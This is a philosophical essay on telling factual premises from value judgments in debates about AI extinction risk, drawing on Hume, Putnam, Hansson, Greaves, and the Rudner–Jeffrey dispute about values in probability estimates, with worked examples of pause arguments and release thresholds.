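# Facts and values in arguments about AI risk, and how to separate them

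## The claim that AI risk arguments are worldviews

Arguments about AI risk concern the harm that advanced artificial intelligence might do, up to killing everyone on Earth, and what governments and companies should do about it. They include forecasts of how capable AI systems will become, whether people will be able to control them, and what a given law would change. They also include judgments about what matters, such as how much economic growth or medical progress is worth giving up for a lower chance of catastrophe. Philosophers call the difference between these kinds of claim the fact–value distinction. It matters here because two people who disagree about building a technology may expect different futures, or may expect the same future and want different things from it. More evidence about AI helps resolve the disagreement only if their expectations differ.

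In the Vox essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* (2025), Sigal Samuel complains that readers of the debate get facts and values together and cannot easily tell them apart. Samuel had been reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI smarter than all of humanity combined, would kill everyone, and that all efforts to build one must be stopped, if necessary by bombing data centres. Yudkowsky has put the odds of extinction at 99.5 percent, and Soares told Samuel that his own figure was "above 95 percent".

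The rival story takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). On this view, AI is like electricity or the internet. It will change a great deal, but societies will adapt as they have before. In Samuel's summary of the position, nothing truly catastrophic will happen if there is safety research and sensible regulation.

Samuel found each story compelling while she was reading it, and compares the experience to seeing the duck-rabbit drawing first as a duck and then as a rabbit. She is trained in philosophy and normally finds it easy to compare an argument with its counterargument and pick the stronger. She couldn't do that here, and took this as a clue that she was looking at two worldviews. This is fairly weak evidence, because a reader might well switch back and forth in the same way between two long chains of purely factual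 reasoning with different starting points.

Her account of what a worldview contains is more useful than the clue. She lists foundational assumptions, evidence and methods for interpreting it, ways of making predictions "and, crucially, values". Because these parts fit together, someone who sees only the finished story may miss a false assumption, or a "smuggled in" value they would reject if they noticed it. The story then seems more plausible than it is, so she recommends examining its parts separately.

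Narayanan and Kapoor, who belong to one of the two camps, had already published nearly the same list. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they repeat their earlier definition, on which a worldview consists of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, epistemic tools, predictions "and (possibly) values". Samuel's "crucially" makes values central to a worldview, while their "possibly" makes values optional. If values are optional, two groups could hold thoroughly conflicting worldviews, each seeming almost a tautology to the people who hold it, and still want the same things. Calling a position a worldview therefore doesn't show that it involves values.

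Samuel's title uses the label as a charge against the pessimists, but their opponents Narayanan and Kapoor apply it to themselves. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the pair by the Substack writer oliviahelens, quotes them as having "the unusual goal of stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition".

### Kinds of premise

A *descriptive premise* is a claim about how the world is, how it will be or what causes what, such as "companies will build superintelligence within twenty years". Evidence could in principle confirm or refute it. A *value premise* is a claim about what is good, bad, permissible or owed to someone, such as "it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives without asking them".

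Some of the foundational assumptions on Samuel's list fit the definition of a descriptive premise awkwardly. An essay in the magazine Phi/AI traces the prediction that everyone dies to metaphysical assumptions such as "the universe is dead by default". It is hard to say what observation would refute that assumption, but it is still a claim about how things are. A person could accept it and hold any moral views, so it counts as a descriptive premise.

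A *hidden premise* is one that an argument needs but its author leaves out. Soares gave Samuel a good example when he objected to the word "risk". People in a car careening toward a cliff, he said, don't discuss "gravity risk"; they shout to stop the car. The comparison works because everybody supplies the hidden premise that the passengers shouldn't die, so leaving it out misleads nobody. But if the car were an ambulance carrying a dying patient, on a road that might end at a cliff, stopping could endanger the patient. "Stop the car" would then depend on a judgment about how much that danger matters, and passengers could reasonably want that judgment stated.

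Some people dispute even the premise about the cliff when the passengers stand for humanity. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to people who ask whether it might be for the best if a smarter species replaced ours. They think few people hold this view, though they count some top AI researchers and executives among them. Someone who held it could accept the 99.5 percent figure without being troubled by it.

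Hidden premises are often descriptive. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's case mostly makes sense only if machines "awaken" and come to have intentions in the full sense, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider irrelevant. If this criticism is right, the missing premise is about the nature of minds, and being more open about their moral views would not supply it.

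Readers also easily mistake epistemic standards for values. An *epistemic standard* is a rule about belief, such as who bears the burden of proof or how far to trust a long theoretical argument. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason, applies one when it calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) applies another when it complains that the book offers parables and analogies where a reader would expect evidence, and never lays out its premises clearly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus puts the burden of proof on the other side. He thinks the book is deeply flawed, but holds that nobody should ignore the possibility of a rogue AI, because nobody can rule it out.

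These people might all care equally about human survival, but they differ over how much proof a frightening claim needs before it deserves belief, or at least attention. An epistemic standard is normative because it tells people how they ought to reason, but it isn't an ethical value. Finding such a standard in an argument doesn't show that the argument also contains a view about whose lives count.

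### Hume's gap and a four-line argument

The reason for sorting premises this way goes back to David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he remarked that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case, and then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought". Hume thought the new word expresses a new relation, and that the writer owes the reader an explanation of where it came from. Philosophers usually take the lesson to be that purely descriptive premises cannot entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do, so an argument for such a conclusion needs at least one normative premise.

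John Searle disputed this. He argued that if Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that Jones ought to pay, because promising means placing oneself under an obligation. A common reply is that the practice of promising already includes a rule about what promisers owe, and that Searle's premise relies on that rule. Even if Searle is right, the exception is too narrow to matter much here. An AI company that has promised to halt training under certain conditions may be obliged to halt, just as Jones is obliged to pay, but the claim that the whole world should stop doesn't rest on any such promise.

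A short argument for a pause shows where the "ought" gets in:

1. Advanced AI has a given chance of killing everyone. (Descriptive premise.)
2. A pause in building it would lower that chance. (Descriptive premise.)
3. That reduction is worth the pause's costs. (Value premise.)
4. So the world ought to pause. (Conclusion, a recommendation.)

Suppose two sisters both put the chance in line 1 at 10 percent, and both think that a ten-year pause would reduce it to 6 percent. (The figures are invented.) One thinks that lowering the risk of human extinction by four percentage points is worth almost any sacrifice. The other has a disease that she expects AI to help cure sooner, and she thinks ten years is too long to ask people in her position to wait. She rejects line 3, so the conclusion no longer follows from the lines she accepts. More evidence for the 10 percent wouldn't answer her objection,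 because she already accepts that figure.

Evidence could still change her mind in another way. Line 3 is a judgment about a reduction of a particular size, and if she came to think that the pause would cut the chance from 60 percent to 5, she might well accept the delay. The facts determine what the pause would gain and lose, and she uses her values to weigh the gains against the losses. For the same reason, the value premise attracts little notice when someone as certain as Yudkowsky states it. Almost any ordinary set of values gives the same verdict at 99.5 percent, but at 10 percent or 1 percent, some of those values begin to give different verdicts.

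Line 3 also mixes fact and value, because it presupposes a descriptive estimate of the harm a pause would do through lost growth, delayed medicine or advantage to a rival state. Someone who rejects the line may think these harms are larger than the first speaker does, or may agree on their size but weigh them differently. The step from line 3 to line 4 requires another premise, that the world ought to do whatever is worth the harm it causes. A libertarian might agree that a pause would be worth it but deny that governments have any right to impose one. Someone else might reach line 4 without line 3, by arguing that nobody may expose billions of people to such a danger without their consent, whatever the benefits. Four lines are enough to show that the argument mixes facts and values, but a careful version would need more.

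Hume's point applies equally to the case for speed. Optimists argue that AI will bring cures and wealth and that a pause would delay them, so there should be no pause. They also need the unstated premise that the benefits of going faster are worth whatever danger comes with them.

People on both sides can also make the opposite mistake and infer a fact from a value. Someone who feels that it would be monstrous to gamble with everyone's life may conclude that the odds must be bad, and someone who feels how wonderful the cures would be may conclude that the danger must be small, but neither feeling is evidence of how large the risk is.

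The omission of line 3 is easy to find in real exchanges. Zvi Mowshowitz's *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) discusses Marcus's review of the book. Marcus reduces the book's central argument to three descriptive premises, about whether superintelligence will come, what it will seek and whether anyone could stop it. He doubts that such an AI would certainly win a conflict with humanity. Mowshowitz replies that this doubt doesn't affect the conclusion as long as Marcus grants the AI "a large chance of winning", which Mowshowitz thinks is enough for "we definitely should not build it". It probably is enough for most readers, but the argument goes from a chance to a "should" without stating line 3. A reader who thought the potential benefits worth a large chance of losing could reasonably ask for that line to be stated.

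### Whether values are present, hidden or decisive

Samuel's phrase about smuggled values runs together three questions that call for different kinds of evidence.

Whether an argument contains values is mostly a matter of logic. If it ends in a recommendation, then on Hume's principle it contains a value premise, so finding one is neither surprising nor a criticism. An argument that ends in a forecast need not contain one. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional forecast, and a person could believe it without wanting anything in particular. The demand that everyone stop is a recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor are unusually explicit about making both kinds of claim. They write that the statement "AI is normal technology" is a description of present AI, a prediction and a prescription about how to treat it.

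An author's worldview may also include values that the author's argument doesn't need. Samuel reports that Yudkowsky originally wanted to hasten superintelligence, and that he still thinks it desirable if someone can make it safe, because it could help humanity settle elsewhere before the sun dies. He told her that the species has nothing else to bet on for "colonizing the galaxies". Many people don't share that value, but the case for stopping doesn't require it, since not wanting to be killed is enough. The value also supports both sides, because it makes extinction worse but also makes it worse never to build superintelligence.

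Whether values are hidden depends on the text and on who is reading it. Yudkowsky and Soares state theirs in an online supplement, so readers who visit the website can find them. They say that they have "broad cosmopolitan values", that they don't expect AIs to fulfil them and that they would count this as a great tragedy. They add that most people simply don't want to be killed or to have their family or friends killed. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that their view is "as much a prescription as a prediction". Readers can tell from this that the view has a value premise, but not what the premise is or how Narayanan and Kapoor would weigh a small chance of disaster against the benefits of carrying on.

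Whether values drive the disagreement is by far the hardest of the three to settle, because we would have to know whether the two sides would still disagree if they agreed on the facts. On the surface, much of the disagreement is factual. A review of the book in Lawfare says that the risk of extinction depends on how hard alignment is (making an AI's goals match what people want), whether a misaligned AI could actually overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. These are all factual questions. Scott Alexander's reply to Pinker's objections, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, also begins with a factual question, whether intelligence is a quantity that can keep rising past the human level. Alexander does make an ethical judgment when he calls Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable, but that judgment is about how to conduct an argument.

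Narayanan and Kapoor similarly describe their exchanges with Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Alexander thinks a great deal depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think it matters little, because the bottlenecks that slow the building and use of powerful AI lie outside the technology, and better designs would not remove them. When they write about the limits of human ability, they mean the limits of people equipped with tools, including AI, and they complain that Alexander replied as though they meant biological limits. These differences in causal theory and vocabulary are enough to make people with different worldviews talk past each other, even without any ethical disagreement.

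Values can still affect whether people find the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz describes a reviewer called Nostream, who rejects much of the book's reasoning and puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, yet regards even that as unacceptably high. Yudkowsky's estimate is some 80 percentage points higher, and he also finds the danger unacceptable. Their large factual disagreement makes little difference here because they share a judgment about how much danger is too much. Two people who gave the same estimate but disagreed about what to do would also reveal the role of values. Such cases are rare in exchanges over the book, since the participants mostly argue about each other's estimates.

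## Value judgments in the words "risk", "safety" and "existential"

The argument for a pause began with the chance that AI kills everyone, and "kills everyone" is plain description. Most people who write about the subject instead discuss the risks of AI, whether a system is safe, and how likely an existential catastrophe is. The words "risk", "safe" and "existential" can each add a value judgment to a sentence that reads like a forecast, so a reader who looks for values only in the recommendations will miss some of them.

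### Four meanings of "risk"

The philosopher Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, lists four common meanings of "risk":

- an unwanted event that may or may not happen, as when people call lung cancer a risk for smokers;
- the cause of such an event, as when they call smoking a risk;
- the probability of such an event, as when they put a smoker's risk of lung cancer at 10 percent;
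- the expected severity of such an event, which is its probability multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be.

Analysts often measure severity in deaths. If 200 divers each face a 0.1 percent chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 0.2. With AI, the probability of harm can be small while the expected severity is large. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people gives an expected 800,000 deaths. Someone who says that the risk from AI is small should therefore specify whether they mean its probability or its expected severity.

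All four meanings involve something unwanted, and people want different things. In Hansson's example, a tourist who hopes for a sunny week talks about the "risk" of rain, while a farmer whose crops need water talks about the "chance" of rain. They can agree on how likely rain is without agreeing on whether it would be welcome. So when "risk" means the probability of a particular event, writers can easily remove the value judgment by naming the event and saying "probability" instead.

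Expected severity is harder to separate from values, because calculating it requires choosing a measure of severity, and that choice is a value judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that different measures give different risks. A count of deaths, for instance, leaves out everyone who survives under a dictatorship.

Multiplying severity by probability can also be disputed. Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die with a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but advocates of precaution would give priority to preventing the larger, less probable accident. Hansson adds that the calculation ignores who bears the danger and who profits from it. Risking your own life to make a fortune is morally different from risking someone else's life to make one, even if the expected deaths are the same.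 This matters for AI because a company's owners may gain from a system that endangers people who own no shares in the company.

The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the field, also points out in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* that if an outcome is bad enough, its expected severity is large no matter how unlikely it is. By that reasoning, someone who heard that their next sneeze would blow up the universe would have a "reason" never to sneeze again. This is a good objection to acting on tiny probabilities, but a much weaker one against people who put the chance of extinction at 10 percent.

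Risk also depends on facts. A hiker who doesn't know whether grass snakes are poisonous runs no risk of being poisoned by one, because grass snakes have no poison. In *Risk* (2010), Hansson rejects both the view that physical facts alone determine risk and the view that risk is a social construction independent of those facts. He concludes that risk is "both fact-laden and value-laden", and that the main task is to identify the facts and values in a given statement and see how they combine.

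### Can a word be split into a description and a verdict?

Philosophers use the label *thick terms*, which comes from Bernard Williams, for words that both describe and evaluate, and contrast them with thin terms such as "good" and "wrong". Calling an act wrong gives almost no information about what happened. Calling it selfish also criticises it, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, an act can be selfish only if the agent put herself ahead of others to some degree.

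Thick terms make it hard to sort premises into descriptions and values. Putnam (2004) uses them in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* to argue that the two are entangled, and his main example is "cruel". Someone who tells a parent that her child's teacher is very cruel is criticizing him, and couldn't add "and a very good teacher" without some explanation. But a historian can also write that a king's cruelties provoked a rebellion, which is a causal claim that evidence might refute.

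Putnam thinks that nobody can state the descriptive part of "cruel" without using the word itself or a synonym. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that one can separate the description from the evaluation by saying that a person "was caused to suffer deeply" and leaving open whether that was wrong. Putnam replies that "cruel" doesn't mean causing deep suffering. Surgeons caused terrible pain before there were anaesthetics, and they were not normally being cruel. Someone who deliberately corrupts a gifted young person to stop him from fulfilling his talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. The phrase "deep suffering" also involves evaluation. To apply "cruel" with any discernment, a speaker has to be able to take up, at least in imagination, the point of view of people who object to cruelty.

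John McDowell argues that the description in the word "cruel" can't be separated from the value judgment. If it could, an outsider could learn the description and pick out exactly the acts that insiders call cruel, without understanding why they object to them. McDowell thinks no outsider could do this.

Defenders of the split deny that it would give an outsider this ability. In the analysis by Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, which the Encyclopedia sets out, "distributively just" means roughly that a distribution is good and has certain properties that make any distribution good. The meaning of the word doesn't specify those properties. An outsider who knows only that the word applies to distributions can't predict its use, because he doesn't know which properties the insiders think make a distribution good. The analysis still separates the kind of thing the word applies to from the judgment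 that it is good.

There is also a practical reason to separate description from evaluation. Simon Blackburn points out that a critic may want to object to the way people apply "cute" to adult women. To do so, the critic must notice what those people are responding to and deny that it deserves admiration. Blackburn thinks this would be impossible if description and admiration were inseparable. Philosophers who reject the split reply that even an inseparable concept can entail some description, which the critic can use. The dispute is open, but both sides allow that a speaker can say a good deal about what a thick term describes. Putnam argues against an *absolute* dichotomy between facts and values, so his argument doesn't show that distinguishing them is pointless.

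### Testing "safe" and "catastrophe"

The researchers on Phil-Risk, a project in the philosophy of risk, concluded that "risk" and "safety" are both thick concepts, meaning that they describe and evaluate at once. They also concluded that the evaluative side of these concepts doesn't undermine their objective side, according to the *Final Report Summary* published by CORDIS, the European Union's research service.

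Suppose two engineers agree that a bridge has a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapsing this year, but only one of them calls it safe. They disagree only about how much danger is acceptable to the people who cross it. Here it is easy to separate the description, which is the probability of collapse, from the verdict that this probability is low enough. The claim "This AI model is safe" should be split the same way, as should a "low risk" rating in a company's report. The speaker needs to say which harms she has in mind, how likely they are when people use the model in a given way, and what level she considers acceptable, so that a listener can accept her figures even if he rejects her verdict.

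However, drugs provide a counterpart to Putnam's surgeon. A drug that kills one patient in a hundred may be safe enough for people who are dying of cancer, but nobody would call it a safe headache pill. No single probability can serve as the descriptive meaning of "safe", because the acceptable level depends on what people stand to gain and what alternatives they have. Elstein and Hurka's kind of analysis fits this quite well. On such an analysis, something is safe if it keeps certain harms below certain levels, which the word doesn't specify, and if that is good enough. So no single description can replace "safe" everywhere, but a reader can usually find one for a particular sentence, which is enough to check a particular argument.

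Even then, some of the harms may need splitting into factual and evaluative parts. Deaths and stolen money are easy to count, but "manipulation", a common item on lists of AI harms, is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. People who disagree about when persuasion becomes objectionable will count different conversations as manipulation.

"Catastrophe" is harder to define without a value judgment. For ordinary disasters, a description such as "an event that kills at least a million people" captures most of what we mean. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that we call the Boxing Day tsunami a catastrophe partly because we naturally count the deaths as part of the event. In an existential catastrophe, most of the loss is spread over the whole future that would otherwise have followed, so judging its size requires a view of what that future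 would have been worth. A speaker can still describe the world after the event in neutral terms, but which worlds count as catastrophes depends on a value judgment, so Putnam is right here that the evaluation guides the use of the word.

The inconsistent vocabulary of the AI debate makes the value judgments in these words harder to notice. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) complain in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that it is often unclear whether "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" name different categories of risk or the same one. They find this problem on both sides of the debate. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns of existential risk, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Aidan Gomez, who criticises the focus on existential risk, switches between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios"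 and "long-term risks".

### Definitions of existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* is about risks that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Swoboda and colleagues know of these wider definitions but propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction, since arguments about AI are mostly about that.

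"Premature" is one of several words in the wide definitions that need attention, because calling an extinction premature requires a standard for how long humanity should have lasted, as well as a claim about timing. Greaves explains that a definition needs the word because humanity will die out eventually, if only from the heat death of the universe, and an extinction as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions.

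"Permanent" is descriptive, though very hard to check. Greaves imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the world with the help of AI. People living shortly afterwards could not be certain whether the regime would last, and therefore whether they had just lived through an existential catastrophe.

"Potential" also implies a value judgment, though it sounds descriptive. Humanity has the potential for endless tyranny, and nobody would mourn losing that, so the potential that matters must be for something good. Bostrom's word "desirable" makes this explicit, while Ord's phrase leaves the reader to supply it. An older wording of Bostrom's, quoted in *Endgame Philosophy*, also leaves it to the reader, saying only that an outcome would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

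Three cases show how much depends on how these words are defined. In the first, an engineered virus kills every human being and no thinking machines survive. In the second, population, wealth and technology stay at about today's level for as long as people exist. In the third, people have fewer and fewer children over several centuries, the last of them die in comfort, and intelligent machines carry on without them.

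| Is it an existential catastrophe? | Bostrom: "desirable future development" | Ord: "humanity's longterm potential" | Extinction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by a virus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent stagnation at today's level | Yes, if far more desirable development was possible | Yes, if most of the potential lay beyond today's level | No |
| Peaceful replacement by machines | Only if the machines' future is drastically less desirable | Depends on whether the machines are moral agents and what they achieve | Yes |

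Nobody dies early in the stagnant world, and its people live about as well as people do now. Someone who hopes that humanity will settle other galaxies will think that humanity has lost nearly everything, while someone else may consider a million more years of ordinary human life a splendid success. Both can apply Ord's definition correctly and disagree about whether the stagnation is an existential catastrophe. The choice of definition also affects the argument about a pause. If a worldwide ban on AI froze technology at today's level for good, the ban might itself be an existential catastrophe on a wide definition. On the extinction-only definition it would not be one, though the loss might still be enormous.

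Defining existential risk as extinction also covers peaceful replacement, which may not be bad. In IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres discusses a future in which *Homo sapiens* gradually evolves into another species. This would count as an existential risk under that definition, although it "looks positively desirable". Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction. Greaves similarly holds that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors are intelligent and sentient. She adds in a footnote that replacement by machines that feel nothing might not be a catastrophe either, if they went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

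*Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Ord, who accounts for our successors by saying that "humanity" should cover any "new kinds of moral agents" that we give rise to. Whether humanity has survived would then depend partly on what our machine successors are like, so checking for living humans would not be enough to settle it.

Bostrom's definition has an odd result for the scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A superintelligence that kills every human is itself intelligent life that originated on Earth, so intelligent life has not gone extinct. The event is an existential catastrophe only if what the AI does with the future is drastically less desirable than what might have been. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that it would be, but the most familiar forecast in the debate still qualifies only because of a value judgment about the aftermath, whereas the deaths are enough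 under the extinction-only definition.

### The objection that the wide definitions assume a utopia

In the Truthdig essay, Torres calls extinction the "colloquial" meaning of existential risk and the loss of long-term potential the "canonical" one. Torres argues that people who use the canonical meaning have a particular potential in mind, which includes colonising the universe and running vast computer simulations full of happy digital people. Most of humanity never chose this ideal, and Torres thinks few people would regard it as a moral catastrophe if those digital people never existed. Torres also complains that the literature hardly considers what a good future would look like from non-Western perspectives or for other animals. Torres concludes that readers should care about extinction but needn't care about existential risk in the canonical sense.

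The objection is strongest against one of Bostrom's formulations, which defines an existential risk as anything that would prevent humanity from reaching "technological maturity". By this he means economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. This is a specific ideal, and a person could reject it without being confused.

The wide definitions also imply a ranking of disasters that many people would find strange. According to one study Torres cites, about three billion people would survive a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. If the survivors could rebuild, the war would not be an existential catastrophe, but permanent stagnation, which kills nobody, might be. *Endgame Philosophy* similarly objects that Bostrom's categories exclude genocide from existential risks by definition.

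In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the field's most influential framework, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", wrongly combines the study of extinction with a contested ethics of the far future. They also argue that the people who hold this moral outlook are unrepresentative of humanity, and that the definitions built on it are ambiguous. This criticism is more useful than the one about digital people because it suggests a remedy. Researchers could study what might cause extinction separately from how bad extinction would be, and study both separately from what sort of future is worth wanting.

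Defenders of a wide definition can reply that a definition limited to extinction leaves out too much. Greaves describes a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. She also describes a permanent worldwide dictatorship in which most people's lives go badly. Someone with no interest in space colonies or digital minds could think either outcome about as bad as extinction, and would want a word that covers all three.

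They can also deny that the definition assumes any one ideal. Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, and she allows that value other than welfare might count. In a passage quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, Ord says his focus on humanity isn't meant to exclude the value of the environment or of other animals. On this reading, the definition leaves open what humanity's "potential" is, and Torres can take it to be a future without simulations.

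The narrow definition does not remove every value judgment either. It has the advantage of making it a factual matter whether an existential catastrophe has happened, but the word "catastrophe" still implies that extinction is terrible. Greaves notes that even this is controversial. Some theories of population ethics do not clearly imply that extinction would be good or bad, and some people think an early end to humanity would be good for other animals.

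I find no way for a defender to keep both advantages at once.

Leaving the blank open answers the charge of utopianism, but people who fill it in differently will use the same phrase for different sets of events.

### One forecast, several probabilities

Suppose four people agree completely about what may happen over the next thousand years. They all see a 5 percent chance of extinction by a virus, a 10 percent chance of permanent stagnation and a 15 percent chance of peaceful replacement by machines, and they expect something much better otherwise. Someone then asks each of them for the probability of an existential catastrophe.

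The one who means human extinction adds the probabilities of the virus and the replacement and says 20 percent. The other three use a wide definition. One of them thinks stagnation would waste nearly everything worth having but the machines would be worthy heirs, so she says 15 percent. Another agrees about stagnation but thinks a future without humans is worth very little, and says 30 percent. The last would be content with either stagnation or replacement and says 5 percent.

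The highest answer is six times the lowest, and no evidence about AI could narrow the gap, because the four people already agree on how likely each event is. The same question can also hide a real disagreement. A fifth person, who means human extinction by "catastrophe", might put the chance of a deadly virus at 15 percent and rule out both stagnation and replacement. Her answer would match that of the woman who welcomes the machines, although she thinks the virus is three times as likely as that woman does. Asking all five for the probability of each outcome separately would distinguish disagreements about the future from disagreements about what to call a catastrophe.

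## Value judgments in estimates of probability

Asking for the probability of one named event, such as human extinction by 2100, avoids the value judgment in a word like "catastrophe", so the premise looks purely descriptive. The argument for a pause gave the chance that AI kills everyone in its first line and weighed the costs later. Some philosophers of science argue that these steps can't be separated so neatly, because researchers estimating the chance already rely on values to decide how much evidence is enough.

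### Rudner's argument

Scientists choose what to study, and they have preferences like everyone else. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought that these familiar observations proved very little. A biologist might take up cancer research for moral reasons and make no further moral judgments while doing it. If her preferences distort her results, she is just doing the work badly. Rudner wanted to show that even a scientist who does the work perfectly has to make value judgments. His argument runs as follows:

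1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So making ethical judgments is part of a scientist's work.

Few people dispute line 2. Douglas (2009), in *Science Wars and Policy Wars*, points out that science can predict the tides and the paths of cannonballs but cannot provide certainty, because there is always a gap between the evidence and the theory.

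Rudner supports line 4 with two examples from factories. We would want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. We would need much less evidence to accept that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Statisticians make the same kind of choice when they set a significance level. At the 5 percent level, they will wrongly report an effect in about one in twenty of the tests where there is none. Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

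He also wonders about the physicists of the Manhattan Project, who built the first atomic bomb. He asks how probable they thought it had to be that the explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, why that probability was high enough, and whether they ever put the question to themselves in this form. This is the closest of his examples to the AI debate, because a small group decided for everyone else how much assurance was enough.

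Philosophers use Carl Hempel's term *inductive risk* for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. This risk raises ethical questions when one mistake would be much worse than the other.

Rudner's argument also complicates the distinction between epistemic standards and ethical values. A rule about how much proof a claim needs is an epistemic standard. But if Rudner is right, people can have ethical reasons for adopting a strict or lax one, so two people may disagree about the burden of proof because they disagree about which mistake would be worse.

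### Jeffrey's reply and the cost of a mistake

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects line 1. Suppose that tests on a sample make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so no single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis would suit both the doctor and the vet. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should give them both the probability and let each decide what to do.

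If Jeffrey is right, the estimate can be free of ethical values, which come in when somebody acts on it. He illustrates such a decision with a skater who wonders whether the ice on a lake will hold. She multiplies the value of each outcome by her degree of belief in it, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the higher total. If she thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and a soaking would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good, she should skate.

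The same method gives a rule for deciding whether to treat an AI system as safe. Let *p* be the probability that the system will do serious harm if its developer releases it. The developer can make two mistakes. Trusting a harmful system costs *H*, and holding back a harmless one costs *D*, the cost of needless delay. Suppose for simplicity that the right decision costs nothing in either case. Then:

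- releasing the system has an expected cost of *p* × *H*;
- holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *D*.

Releasing is better if *pH* is less than (1 − *p*)*D*. Adding *pD* to both sides turns this into *p*(*D* + *H*) < *D*, so the developer should treat the system as safe only if

*p* < *D* / (*D* + *H*).

If *H* is 9 times *D*, the threshold is 1/10, or 10 percent. If *H* is 99 times *D*, it is 1/100, or 1 percent. Now suppose that two regulators look at the same tests and both estimate the probability of harm at 5 percent:

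| | *H* is 9 times *D* | *H* is 99 times *D* |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10% | 1% |
| Expected cost of release | 0.45 *D* | 4.95 *D* |
| Expected cost of holding back | 0.95 *D* | 0.95 *D* |
| Verdict | Release | Hold back |

Like the engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge was safe, they reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence, and neither has misread it.

*D* and *H* depend partly on facts, as the downsides of a pause do, so the regulators may also disagree about facts. *H* includes only the harm that holding the system back would prevent. If a rival company is about to release an equally dangerous system, *H* is smaller and the threshold is higher.

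The rule also assumes that comparing expected losses is the right way to choose. Someone who objects to imposing dangers on people without their consent could reject that assumption.

### Choices that come before the number

Rudner had already considered the proposal that scientists should report only probabilities. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 percent. She could be wrong about that too, so she still has to decide whether her evidence is strong enough to accept it.

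Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. He conceded, however, that Rudner's objection was one of the strongest against his view, and that the difficulties might be fatal to it. Douglas sides with Rudner in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. She argues that estimating the uncertainty only moves the value judgment to the estimate itself, because somebody must then decide whether the estimate is accurate enough. She adds that, to her knowledge, Rudner's critics never addressed this point, but Jeffrey did address it in a few sentences on his last page.

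Rudner's answer doesn't seem logically decisive. A person who says she is 5 percent confident may just be describing her state of mind, which doesn't require her to accept any further hypothesis. Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* renews the defence of Jeffrey, drawing on theories of rational belief. But someone who has to decide about an AI system wants a figure based on good data and sensible methods, not just a description of an expert's state of mind. Douglas thinks values enter through the choice of those data and methods.

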